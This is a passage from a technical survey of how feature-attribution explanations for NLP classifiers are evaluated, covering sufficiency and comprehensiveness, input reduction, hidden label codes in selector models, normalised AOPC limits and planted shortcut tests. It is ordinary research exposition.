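Hase and colleagues used blocked attention for LIME, the searches and the final scores, so the choice of replacement function does not explain why search beat LIME in their comparison. Counterfactual training should also make that choice matter less, though it would not reconcile leave-one-out with marginalisation, because they measure different things.

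### Every measure has a method that wins

Zhou and Shah take the circularity to its logical end. They say that an explanation *ê* *solves* a measure *m* for a text *x* if

*m(x, ê) ≥ m(x, e)*

for every possible explanation *e*, where higher values are better. Every measure they consider can be a target for a search in this way, a property they call *solvability*.

Zhou and Shah prove that no method can beat leave-one-out on two single-word tests, so neither test requires a search. The first measures the rank correlation between a method's scores and the fall in confidence when each word is removed. Leave-one-out scores are those falls, so the correlation is 1. The second checks whether removing the top-ranked word changes the label. Leave-one-out ranks the word with the largest fall first, and Zhou and Shah argue that removing this word is the most likely to change the label.

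The second half of the proof holds strictly only for two labels, where the prediction changes once confidence falls below 0.5. Suppose a hypothetical three-label classifier gives entailment 0.50, neutral 0.30 and contradiction 0.20. Removing one word changes these to 0.38, 0.31 and 0.31, and removing another changes them to 0.42, 0.45 and 0.13. Leave-one-out ranks the first word higher because removing it lowers confidence in entailment by 0.12 instead of 0.08, but only removing the second word changes the label. Zhou and Shah's experiments use two labels, so this exception doesn't affect them.

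The relationship also works in reverse. For any explanation method *d*, one can define the measure

*m(x, e) = −‖e − d(x)‖*

which is the distance from *d*'s own explanation, with a minus sign so that closer is better. Method *d* then wins by construction. A first place is therefore worth no more than the argument for the measure.

Zhou and Shah ask why anyone who accepts sufficiency and comprehensiveness as signs of a good explanation would use a method that optimizes something else. They do not conclude that researchers should abandon these measures. But if the explanation that scores best on a measure is unacceptable, the measure was already a poor one.

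One can accept a measure without accepting this conclusion, because the measure might stop separating good methods from bad ones once somebody optimises it. This is Goodhart's law, and Zhou and Shah treat it as a possibility to test.

### Two tests for overfitting

If beam search had merely exploited the formulas for sufficiency and comprehensiveness, it should do badly on other measures. Zhou and Shah tried four, still using deletion and the same RoBERTa sentiment classifier. Three of them gave usable results:

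| Method | Texts whose label changes when the top word goes (higher is better) | Share of words removed before the label changes (lower is better) | Correlation with single-word effects (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 25.0% | 25.2% | 0.438 |
| LIME | 25.5% | 28.1% | 0.527 |
| Leave-one-out | 26.4% | 40.6% | 1.000 |
| Shapley values | 23.0% | 36.1% | 0.369 |
| Integrated gradients | 16.9% | 39.6% | 0.369 |
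| Plain gradients | 10.5% | 54.5% | 0.162 |
| Random order | 3.4% | 72.3% | 0.004 |

Beam search did well on all three measures, so its results did not come only from exploiting details of the score it optimizes. But it came first only on the measure closest to comprehensiveness, which, like comprehensiveness, removes words from the top of the ranking. LIME beat it on the other two.

The fourth measure adds words to an empty text, least important first, and checks whether the classifier's confidence rises steadily. Random order scored best on it. Zhou and Shah attribute this to words that count against the label. A good ranking puts these words at the bottom, so the test adds them first. Confidence then falls before it rises, which gives the good ranking a lower score than a random one.

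The search may also overfit the classifier. Removing a word might change the confidence sharply in one partial sentence and hardly at all in others, and the search could rank the word highly because of that one case. LIME and Shapley values average over many partial sentences, so a single case has less effect on them.

To check whether beam search relied on many lucky cases, Zhou and Shah added random noise to each word's rank and scored the disturbed rankings. If it did, its scores should drop sharply. At the highest noise level (a standard deviation of 4 ranks), two neighbouring words change places 43% of the time, and words ten ranks apart about 4% of the time. Beam search's scores fell slightly faster than those of other methods on comprehensiveness and on the share of words removed, but it still had the best results.

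A further check compared each method's scores with people's ratings of how positive or negative each word is. Beam search agreed with the ratings better than every other method except LIME. This counts in its favour only if the classifier relies on the words that people find emotional. That assumption is reasonable for film reviews, but it is the kind of human judgement that Jacovi and Goldberg want to keep out of tests of faithfulness.

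These results are good evidence against a narrow kind of overfitting. They leave a broader problem open, because every removal test in the set depends on how the classifier responds to sentences with missing words. The target itself depends on nothing else. Subtracting sufficiency from comprehensiveness, as the beam search does, cancels the confidence on the complete text:

*comprehensiveness − sufficiency = p(only E kept) − p(E removed)*

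The complete text still determines which label *p* refers to, but otherwise the search is maximising a difference between two outputs on ablated inputs.

### Confidence in meaningless remnants

*Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) examined earlier how classifiers respond to such inputs. Its method, *input reduction*, repeatedly removes the least important word and stops just before the prediction would change. The remaining words should be the ones that matter most.

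They applied it to SNLI and to question answering about passages of text (the SQuAD dataset) and about pictures. They shortened only the question, or the second sentence in SNLI, and left the passage, picture or first sentence intact. They used beam search to find the shortest remnants, which averaged 2.3 words for both kinds of question and 1.5 words for SNLI.

A model correctly answered the question *What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?* with a confidence of 0.78, and gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91 when the question was just *did*. As an explanation, *did* would have a sufficiency of −0.13, which is better than the score for the whole question. In an SNLI example, the first sentence describes a man and a woman dancing in the street. The model labels the second sentence, *Two man is dancing on the street*, a contradiction. It gives the same label when the second sentence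 is just *dancing*, which the first sentence plainly supports.

Feng and colleagues asked crowd workers to do the same tasks with 200 examples each, all of which the model had got right. With the remnants, people's score on the passage questions fell from 81 to 32, and their accuracy on SNLI's entailment examples fell from 76% to 28%. Accuracy fell much less for contradictions, from 76% to 61%, and hardly at all for neutral pairs. When workers chose between a remnant and an equally short version with words removed at random, they preferred each about equally often.

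A remnant that people find meaningless may still be a good explanation, since a model need not reason as people do. Ju and colleagues trained BERT on RACE, a multiple-choice reading dataset, then replaced the questions with empty text. The model kept its original answer 64% of the time, so an explanation that assigned those questions little importance could be faithful. Similarly, the search may have reduced the question to "did" because the passage about Tesla was enough to produce the answer. A developer can check by removing "did" too. If the confidence stays at 0.91, the model needed no word in the question, and the search kept "did" only because it had to leave something.

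Other remnants are harder to defend. In one question about a free advertisement, one step of the reduction removed a single word that had seemed unimportant, and "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important. A ranking that changes this much is weak evidence of how the model used the complete question.

Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence, because training rewards a model for high confidence on ordinary examples but never for low confidence on nonsense. They therefore fine-tuned their models to give the right label on ordinary examples and to spread probability evenly over the labels on remnants. Accuracy hardly changed, and the remnants grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words for the passage questions but only from 1.5 to 2.2 for SNLI.

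This remedy could harm sentiment classifiers. Input reduction might shorten the film review to "superb", which does support a positive label, and the fine-tuning would then train the model to make a low-confidence prediction for that word. Counterfactual training avoids this because it keeps the original labels.

Hase and colleagues' results on SNLI fit the overconfidence account. Random search found sets of words that on average kept all of a standard model's confidence, but it could not do so after counterfactual training. Its comprehensiveness scores also got worse on all five datasets. Hase and colleagues explain that unfamiliar inputs make both sufficiency and comprehensiveness easier to optimise, because more sets of words push the confidence to 0 or 1. However, sufficiency changed much less on the other datasets, so near-perfect sufficiency is not always a sign of this problem.

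### Better scores with the same explanations

The classifiers in these experiments were not designed to respond strangely to missing words, but Hsia and colleagues deliberately changed a classifier's response to find out how far the scores could rise without any improvement in the explanations. Texts with words removed are easy to tell apart from ordinary texts, so Hsia and colleagues combined the classifier with a second model that recognises these ablated inputs and changes the confidence only for them. On ordinary texts, the combined system typically gave the same predictions and explanations as the original classifier.

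The table gives comprehensiveness for the film reviews in ERASER (Movies) and for BoolQ, on a scale where 1 equals 100 points. The "attention" method ranks words by the classifier's attention weights.

| Explanation | Movies, original | Movies, modified | BoolQ, original | BoolQ, modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
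| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.65 |

Words chosen at random scored 0.65 after the modification. The best unmodified method, LIME, scored 0.38 on Movies and 0.09 on BoolQ. Sufficiency improved much less, by an average of 0.05 on Movies and 0.20 on BoolQ. It had less room to improve because the original classifier was already about 86% confident on Movies when given only the explanation's words.

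Like Zhou and Shah, Hsia and colleagues hold that a measure worth using should be worth optimising. They note that trying to lower error rates on ImageNet led to real advances in computer vision, and they think the purpose of a benchmark is to be optimised within its rules. But they conclude that sufficiency and comprehensiveness fail this standard, while Zhou and Shah recommend explanations that optimise them.

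The two results are compatible because Zhou and Shah search for a better explanation of a fixed classifier, while Hsia and colleagues alter the classifier and keep the explanation. This manipulation does not affect a developer who compares LIME with a search on one ordinary classifier. It is a much more serious problem for a benchmark that ranks combinations of classifier and explanation method, because a high score may reflect only how the classifier treats incomplete texts.

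Training on ablated inputs teaches a classifier to respond sensibly to them, but the classifier can still recognise them by their mask tokens. In fact, a well-trained model has to detect these tokens to become less certain when words are missing. The training helps a developer who controls the fine-tuning and wants trustworthy scores. It offers no assurance to someone who receives only the scores and has to trust that the classifier was trained this way.

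### A separate evaluator

Explanations can also carry a hidden code. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) studies systems in which a selector picks the important features and a predictor classifies the input from those features alone. When the two are trained together, the selector can classify the input itself and encode the answer in its choice of features. For film reviews, it might keep the word "The" whenever the review is positive and "plot" whenever it is negative. The predictor would soon learn the code, and both words would look like successful explanations.

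This happened with L2X, one such system, on pictures of handwritten digits. Its selector kept only one pixel per picture, but the predictor identified 96.0% of the digits because the pixel's position encoded the digit. Jethani and colleagues prove that one feature is always enough to encode the label this way if the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as labels.

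Their evaluation method, EVAL-X, trains a separate model on inputs in which each feature has a one in two chance of being masked. The model learns to maximise the average of

*ln q(y | x with random features masked)*

where *y* is the true label and *q* is the probability that the evaluator gives it. The masks are random, so they contain no code for it to learn. When EVAL-X received L2X's single pixels, its accuracy was 11.4%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. Removing and retraining would miss the problem, since a model retrained on the selected pixels could learn the code as well.

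Hsia and colleagues found codes that EVAL-X does not catch. In their simplest scheme, an ordinary classifier labels a film review, and the explanation consists of the review's words that are most typical of that label in the training data. The classifier affects the choice of words only through the label. Hsia and colleagues counted a code as detected if EVAL-X's accuracy was more than 10% below the system's own accuracy, which was 92.5%. The code was detected when it used one or five words. It was not detected with ten words, when EVAL-X's accuracy was 83.7%, or with 100 words, when it was 92.4%.

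Suppose the classifier labelled the example review positive because of "cast". The scheme picks "superb", a word typical of positive reviews, and EVAL-X correctly treats it as evidence of a positive review. The procedure doesn't check whether the classifier used "superb", and any other classifier that gave the same label would receive the same explanation.

Whether this is a failure depends on what EVAL-X is for. Jethani and colleagues want features that are relevant to the label, and "superb" is one. EVAL-X also detects arbitrary codes such as the single pixel. But Hase and colleagues had pointed out that a separate evaluator may not reflect how faithful an explanation is to the classifier that made the decision.

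Training on ablated inputs can't solve this problem, because EVAL-X is already trained that way. Its masking scheme also suits short explanations poorly. If each word of a 100-word text has an even chance of staying, the probability that ten or fewer remain is about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, so training includes practically no texts that short. Some of the evaluator's low accuracy with one or five words may therefore come from unfamiliar inputs and not from detecting the code. Masked fine-tuning, which draws a masking rate before masking any words, would correct this. It would also let the deployed classifier serve as its own evaluator, and "superb" would then pass only if that classifier responded to it.

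### Words that were used but can be removed

Even when the right classifier responds sensibly, a word that can be removed may still have played a part in the prediction, as *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* argues. The paper uses the term *hindsight bias* for the mistake of assuming that removable words played no part. Many words turn out to be unnecessary once the answer is known, but the model had to process them to determine that.

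The paper's example is a small network that receives a row of digits and determines whether there are more 8s than 1s. The network is right more than 99% of the time. Its internal states separate the 8s and 1s from the other digits, so it evidently filters out the others and counts the 8s and 1s. But a search for the smallest set of digits that preserves the answer always returns a single 8, because one 8 is more than no 1s, and this explanation leaves out nearly all the digits the network counted.

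Hase and colleagues reply that the search correctly optimised the objective it was given. If the best solution is unsatisfactory, the objective is missing something, and a different search algorithm would not help. They add that the objective in the example is incomplete because it does not specify whether to prefer small or large sets. Critics who want to find the digits that the model "used" should define that term precisely, and a search could then look for them.

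This is a good defence of searching, but making it means accepting the criticism of the scores. Sufficiency measures whether a set of words is enough for the prediction, and no one in this exchange claims that it measures which words the model used. Parallel Local Search's higher scores therefore show only that it is better than LIME at finding sufficient words.

Training on incomplete inputs would solve half of the problem in the digit example. Take the row 8 1 8 8 3 1, and suppose that mask tokens replace the removed digits and that all ten digits are equally common. An ideally trained model allows for the possibility that masked digits are 1s. If it is certain about the complete row, its confidence and the resulting scores are:

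| Digits in the explanation | Confidence with only these kept | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 8 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.90 |
| Two 8s | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.99 |
| All three 8s | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| All the 8s and 1s | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.72 |

A single 8 is no longer enough, so the search would return more of the digits that the model counted, but it would still leave out the 1s. Because the 1s are evidence against the answer, keeping them makes sufficiency worse, and removing them along with the 8s makes comprehensiveness worse. The complete list of digits that the model counted therefore scores worse on both measures than the list with only the 8s, even though the model handles missing digits perfectly.

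## Comparing scores between models

An explanation's score also depends on the classifier that it explains. If LIME reaches a comprehensiveness of 0.75 on one classifier and 0.90 on another, it does not necessarily explain the second one better. Edin and colleagues showed that scores can differ between classifiers even when both explanations are perfectly correct.

### Two linear models

They use a measure called the *area over the perturbation curve*, or AOPC. It removes the words of a text one after another in a given order and averages the fall in the model's output:

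*AOPC = (1/N) · Σ [f(x) − f(x without the first i words)]*

Here *N* is the number of words and *i* runs from 1 to *N*. Comprehensiveness is the AOPC when the most important words are removed first, and sufficiency is the AOPC when the least important are removed first. The best possible comprehensiveness is therefore the highest AOPC of any removal order, and the best possible sufficiency is the lowest.

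The first example consists of two models with four inputs, each of which is 1 if present and 0 if removed:

*f₁ = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄*

*f₂ = 0.0x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄*

Both output 1 when all four inputs are present. In a linear model, the importance of each input is simply its weight, so the correct ranking is known. Removing the inputs in the correct order gives these total falls in output:

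| Model | Order of removal | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *f₁* | most important first | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| *f₂* | most important first | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| *f₁* | least important first | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| *f₂* | least important first | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.35 |

The second model scores better on both measures only because it relies mainly on one input. Edin and colleagues accept that this may be desirable, but they want researchers to measure it separately.

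A flawed explanation of *f₂* can also score the same as the perfect explanation of *f₁*. Suppose it ranks the inputs *x₄*, *x₃*, *x₁*, *x₂*, which puts an input with a weight of 0.2 above one with a weight of 0.7, and a useless input above a useful one. The falls are 0.2, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0. Their average is 0.75, which is mediocre for *f₂* but the best possible score for *f₁*.

### Inputs that work together

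Interactions between inputs also change the possible scores. Edin and colleagues compare two more models:

*f₃ = 0.7(x₁ or x₂) + 0.3(x₃ or x₄)*

*f₄ = 0.7(x₁ and x₂) + 0.3(x₃ and x₄)*

In the OR model, one input from each pair is enough, like one of several redundant adjectives in a review. In the AND model, a pair counts only if both of its inputs are present, like "not" and "bad". Removing *x₁* alone does nothing to the OR model's output but lowers the AND model's output by 0.7. Trying every order gives the limits of the AOPC for each model:

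| Model | Lower limit (best sufficiency) | Upper limit (best comprehensiveness) |
|---|---|---|
| *f₁* | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| *f₂* | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| *f₃* (OR) | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| *f₄* (AND) | 0.65 | 0.925 |

The ranges of the last two models do not overlap. The worst possible ranking for the AND model has a comprehensiveness of 0.65, which is higher than that of the best possible ranking for the OR model.

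### Normalised scores

Edin and colleagues' remedy is to report where a score lies between the two limits for the same model and text:

*normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lower limit) / (upper limit − lower limit)*

This is the formula in their algorithm. The equation in the paper, including the published version, has the upper limit in the numerator instead, which would lower every score by 1.

The correct explanations of *f₁* and *f₂* both have a normalised comprehensiveness of 1, from (0.75 − 0.50) / (0.75 − 0.50) and (0.90 − 0.35) / (0.90 − 0.35) respectively. Both have a normalised sufficiency of 0, which is also perfect because lower is better. The flawed explanation of *f₂* gets (0.75 − 0.35) / 0.55, or about 0.73, so it no longer ties with the correct explanation of *f₁*.

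Normalising does not completely remove the effect of interactions, however. Shapley values are the same for the OR and AND models: 0.35 for *x₁* and *x₂*, and 0.15 for *x₃* and *x₄*. If we rank the inputs by these values and break ties in numerical order, the scores are:

| Model | Comprehensiveness | Normalised | Sufficiency | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *f₃* (OR) | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
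| *f₄* (AND) | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.00 |

The Shapley values are exact for both models, yet the OR model scores better on normalised comprehensiveness and the AND model scores better on normalised sufficiency. For these models, no single ranking is best on both measures. So even after normalisation, a difference in scores can come from how the models combine their inputs.

### Limits in trained classifiers

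To find out how much this matters in practice, Edin and colleagues ran their twelve BERT-style and GPT-2 classifiers on texts from five datasets: Yelp, IMDB and SST-2 for sentiment, AG-News for news topics, and SNLI. They explained the predictions with eight methods: leave-one-out, LIME, KernelSHAP, input × gradient, integrated gradients, attention weights, and two methods that trace contributions through the network, DeepLIFT and DecompX.

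They found exact limits for texts of up to 12 words. On 339 short Yelp reviews, the upper limit was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa classifier trained on IMDB and around 0.8 for a BERT classifier trained on Yelp. A score of 0.25 is therefore close to the best possible for the RoBERTa classifier but poor for the BERT classifier. The classifiers differ in training data as well as architecture, and these Yelp reviews, with a median of five words, are much shorter than IMDB's film reviews. Some of the gap may therefore come from testing the RoBERTa classifier on unfamiliar texts, as well as from differences in how the two models use words.

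For longer texts, Edin and colleagues estimated the limits with beam search and compared rankings before and after normalising. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and −1 if one reverses the other:

| Dataset | Order of models, comprehensiveness | Order of models, sufficiency | Order of methods, comprehensiveness | Order of methods, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
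| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

A correlation of 0.47 means that about a quarter of the pairs of models swapped order. The order of the explanation methods within a model changed much less. Sufficiency on SNLI is an exception to this pattern, and comprehensiveness on SST-2 shows almost no difference, although Edin and colleagues describe the pattern as consistent across all datasets. Normalising mattered most for sufficiency on the sentiment datasets and for comprehensiveness on AG-News. The AG-News and SNLI figures are less certain because each dataset had only three classifiers.

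Normalising cannot change the order of the methods on a single text, because explanations keep their ranking under any positive rescaling and shift that depends only on the model and the input (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*). It can still change the order of their averages over several texts, because it gives more weight to texts with a narrow range. Suppose the limits are 0.1 and 0.9 for one text, and 0.4 and 0.5 for another. Method A scores 0.80 and 0.42, while method B scores 0.70 and 0.48. A has the higher raw average (0.61 against 0.59), but B has the higher normalised average (0.78 against 0.54).

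Large differences between models remained after normalising. DecompX, the best method on the longer Yelp reviews, had a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 for the BERT classifier trained on IMDB but only 0.44 for the RoBERTa one. Edin and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that the methods' simplifying assumptions, such as that words contribute independently, fit the RoBERTa model less well.

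### The work of finding the limits

The beam search runs twice, once for the highest AOPC and once for the lowest. To choose the beam size, Edin and colleagues start at 1 and double it until the limits stay nearly the same twice in a row. A beam size of 5 was enough for four datasets, but AG-News needed 1,000. AG-News texts have a median of 37 words and IMDB reviews have 132, so length doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps an AG-News classifier's output changes little until several words are removed together, so a narrow beam drops the right combination too early.

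Beam search with a beam size of 5 took about a minute for a 100-word text and about ten minutes for a 512-token text, using BERT on a fast graphics card. The limits it finds can be reused for every explanation method. But the search can miss the true extremes, which makes the range too narrow and can push a normalised score above 1. Dividing by the range is also unstable when the two limits are almost equal, which happens when the order of removal hardly matters.

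Raw scores remain common, probably because they need far less computation. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) reports them for several models as differences in log-probability. Such differences have no fixed maximum, so a few texts can dominate a model's average. For example, a fall in probability from 0.9 to 0.0001 counts as 9.1.

*DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of explanations for document-reading models, removes the same percentage of features at each step, so that long and short documents have the same number of steps. This does not change the models' limits. The study also computes the AOPC for random orders, which is a useful reference but cannot replace the limits. In both linear models, a random order scores 0.625 on average. The correct ranking scores 0.125 higher than that in *f₁* and 0.275 higher in *f₂*, so subtracting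 the random score would still make the explanation of *f₂* look better.

### Standard and counterfactually trained classifiers

Edin and colleagues found eleven studies that compare AOPC scores across models, and they warn that these studies' findings may be misleading. One of the studies, by Hase and colleagues, compared standard classifiers with counterfactually trained ones. With random search, comprehensiveness on BoolQ fell from 55.78 points for standard models to 31.62 after counterfactual training, and sufficiency on SNLI worsened from −1.54 to 15.38.

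Hase and colleagues attribute this shift to unfamiliar inputs, which make both measures easier to optimise, and do not see it as a reason to prefer standard models. Edin and colleagues' warning therefore does not weaken Hase and colleagues' main recommendation, but it does raise doubts about the cause of the shift, since two models can have different limits for other reasons.

Parallel Local Search, which all but matched exhaustive search on SST-2, gives better estimates of the limits than random search does. Its best scores changed as follows after counterfactual training:

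| Dataset | Change in sufficiency | Change in comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 15.81 worse | 1.77 worse |
| SST-2 | 3.59 worse | 7.03 worse |
| BoolQ | 2.35 better | 24.98 worse |
| FEVER | 1.62 better | 13.65 worse |
| MultiRC | 0.40 worse | 12.99 worse |
| Evidence Inference | 0.43 worse | 17.60 worse |

The SNLI result fits Hase and colleagues' account well. An explanation at the strictest level keeps only two of 25 tokens, and a model trained on such fragments learns to be less certain about them. Counterfactual training greatly improved accuracy on incomplete SNLI texts, which is independent evidence that the standard models handled those texts badly.

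The long documents show a different pattern, which might have more to do with how the models use words. A classifier trained on random fragments has to use whatever evidence is left, so it may learn to treat more words as interchangeable. That would make it more like the OR model, which has a lower limit for comprehensiveness than the AND model but a better one for sufficiency. Both measures moved in those directions on BoolQ and FEVER. Lower confidence on complete texts could have the same effect, because both measures subtract from that confidence. Unfamiliar inputs may still explain much of the fall in comprehensiveness, but the evidence for this is weaker on the long documents because the accuracy test covered only SNLI.

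Whatever the cause, the limits show that a lower score need not mean a worse explanation. On SST-2, LIME's comprehensiveness fell from 52.42 to 45.75 after counterfactual training, but the best possible score fell from 56.29 to 49.26. LIME therefore reached 93% of the best possible score with both kinds of model. On BoolQ, LIME fell by almost 16 points, yet rose from 71% to 76% of the score that Parallel Local Search found. (These percentages are not normalised scores, which would also require the lowest possible comprehensiveness. The best sufficiency cannot supply it here, because Hase and colleagues keep different numbers of tokens for the two measures.)

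Normalising would not make the ablated inputs any more familiar to the classifier. The search sets the limits by looking for the same classifier's most extreme responses to incomplete texts. If a standard model responds arbitrarily to a fragment, that response can set the limit, and an explanation that relies on it can get a normalised score of 1. To compare models, researchers therefore need both to train them on incomplete texts, so that the responses are meaningful, and to find limits for each model, so that the scores are on a similar scale.

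Counterfactually training several copies of one classifier, changing only the random seed, could help to separate the two explanations for the shift. All the copies would be trained on incomplete texts, so differences between their limits would mostly reflect how each copy uses the words. If those differences were small compared with the 25-point fall on BoolQ, seed-to-seed variation in word use could not explain the fall. It could still come from unfamiliar inputs or from a change in word use caused by the counterfactual training itself.

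## Testing explanations where the right answer is known

Normalised scores share a common scale but still depend on how the classifier responds to missing words. Researchers can avoid this dependence by planting a rule in the training data, so that a few chosen words decide the label. If tests show that a classifier trained on these data follows the rule, those words are the right explanation, and a faithful method should rank them first.

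### Planting a shortcut

A *shortcut* is a simple rule that a model learns from flawed data and that fails elsewhere. Sentiment classifiers trained on IMDB, for example, largely ignore the rest of a review that contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". The procedure in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* plants shortcuts deliberately:

1. Choose a rule, such as "the token #1 means positive and #0 means negative". Neither token occurs in the original data.
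2. Copy some of the training texts, insert the tokens at random positions, and set each copy's label by the rule, whatever the text says. Add the copies to the original data.
3. Build a test set in which every text contains the shortcut.
4. Train one model on the mixed data and another on the original data alone.
5. Check that the first model gets almost every text in the shortcut test set right, while the second does no better than chance.
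6. Explain the first model's predictions and record where each method ranks the planted tokens.

The fifth step justifies treating the planted tokens as the right answer. In the shortcut test set, the labels are unrelated to the rest of the text, so a model that ignored the tokens would get about half of the labels right. Bastings and colleagues found that every model trained on mixed data was at least 99.7% accurate on this test, compared with 50% for models trained on the original data. On ordinary texts, the planted rules lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 points on average.

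The researchers used three kinds of shortcut. In the simplest, a single token determines the label. In the *token in context* version, #0 or #1 determines the label only if a third planted token is also present. In the *ordered pair* version, both #0 and #1 appear, and whichever comes first determines the label. For the last two, they also put single planted tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the labels, so the model had to learn the whole combination.

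### Precision and normalised rank

Let *k* be the number of planted tokens in a text and *L* the text's length. Two scores describe how well a ranking finds the planted tokens:

*precision = (planted tokens among the top k) / k*

*normalised rank = (position of the lowest-ranked planted token) / L*

Higher precision and lower normalised rank are better. Bastings and colleagues report the position itself, without dividing by the length.

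Suppose an ordered pair turns the film review into *The plot #1 is thin but the cast is #0 truly superb*. The text now has 12 tokens, and the label is positive because #1 comes first. Here are the scores for four possible rankings:

| Position of #1 | Position of #0 | Precision | Normalised rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.0 | 2/12 = 0.17 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 3/12 = 0.25 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.5 | 5/12 = 0.42 |
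| 1 | 12 | 0.5 | 12/12 = 1.00 |

The last three rankings have the same precision, but a developer would have to read much further down the last one to discover the rule. Even a perfect ranking has a normalised rank above zero, because two tokens take up two positions.

### Results for BERT and an older network

Bastings and colleagues planted the three shortcuts in SST-2, IMDB, and a collection of Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They trained BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network that processes a text one word at a time. The table shows precision averaged over the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. Ranking the words at random would give a precision of about 0.05.

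| Method | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| Mean of the gradient's slopes | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Input × gradient | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 0.85 | 0.83 |

Gradient length is almost perfect for BERT and mediocre for the LSTM, and integrated gradients with a zero baseline shows the opposite pattern. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's residual connections, which carry each layer's input past the layer unchanged, make its gradients less noisy.

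How well a method works also depends on the kind of shortcut. On the LSTM, input × gradient found the single token every time, but its precision for the token in context was only 0.35 on IMDB. For the same token-in-context shortcut on BERT, LIME had a precision of 0.77, but it often ranked one of the two planted tokens high and the other far down. The lower-ranked token was at position 97 on average, in texts of about 200 tokens, compared with position 2 for gradient length.

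Hase and colleagues added up each token's slopes, which gives the same ranking as taking the mean, so the gap between the first two rows matters for their comparison. Bastings and colleagues blame the same choice for the 12% to 13% accuracy that another group reported when searching for single-token shortcuts in SST-2.

However, gradient length came last among the real methods in Zhou and Shah's removal test. A likely reason is that it has no sign, so in an ordinary review it can rank evidence against the label as highly as evidence for it. The missing sign matters much less with a planted rule, which overrides the other evidence.

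### Details that change the result

For integrated gradients on BERT, the baseline and the choice of output both made a large difference. These are again average precisions over the nine combinations, with 1,000 steps for the mask token:

| Baseline | Explaining the logit | Explaining the probability |
|---|---|---|
| Mask token | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| Zeros | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Padding | 0.36 | 0.27 |

With logits, the mask token did as well as or better than zeros on all nine combinations. With probabilities, zeros did better on five of them. Aghababaei and colleagues had found that the mask token was the worst of four baselines on sufficiency and comprehensiveness. The two studies used different models, tasks and tests, so we can't tell which difference caused the disagreement, and neither result supports a general rule about baselines. Increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 mattered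 much less than the choice of baseline or the choice between logits and probabilities.

The choice of what LIME substitutes for removed words had a smaller effect. On BERT with 3,000 samples, average precision was 0.83 with the unknown-word token, 0.78 with the mask token and 0.76 with deletion. Bastings and colleagues suggest this is because the unknown-word token appears during fine-tuning and the mask token never does. That explanation is consistent with the argument for training a classifier on the same replacement that its explanations will use.

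All these figures come from one training run per model. Small differences between methods may therefore not last if someone repeats the experiment.

### Randomising the labels

A planted marker is a fair test only if the model must use it to do well. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found that an earlier test with dog and bird pictures failed this condition. Each animal was matched to a type of background, so a model trained on the pictures could do well with the animal alone, the background alone, or both. The test's designers had nevertheless concluded that a correct explanation must highlight the background.

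Their solution is to weaken the original evidence. They keep each training label with probability *r* and flip it otherwise, then add a marker that depends on the new label. With two labels, the expected accuracy of a model that ignores the marker is at most

*max(r, 1 − r)*

At *r* = 0.5, the original text carries no information about the label, so any model that is reliably more than 50% accurate must use the marker. A small test set could still mislead, since guessing gets at least 60 of 100 texts right about 3% of the time. With 1,000 texts, the chance of getting at least 60% right by guessing is less than one in a billion.

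Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. An LSTM with an attention layer learned the rule and was over 97% accurate. Articles were 7.9% of the words but received only 8.6% of the attention in the first run, barely more than if attention were spread evenly over all words. In a second version, only the articles in one half of each review depended on the label. Over 11 training runs on one such dataset, the relevant articles received 15.9% of the attention on average, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points. Variation this large is a reason to repeat these tests with several random seeds.

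Zhou and colleagues also point out that a model can use a marker's absence. If only positive texts have a marker, the model may label a text negative because the marker is missing. A list of important words in the text cannot show this, since the marker is not there to be listed. Methods based on removing features can easily hide a marker in the text but are unlikely to add a missing one.

### Beam search on planted words

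Zhou and Shah used randomised labels to test their beam search. They altered the sentiment data in three ways:

- **Short additions:** one word at the beginning or end of the text, such as "excellent" for positive or "awful" for negative.
- **Long additions:** a sentence in the same places, such as *Surely recommend it!* or *Not worth the money!*
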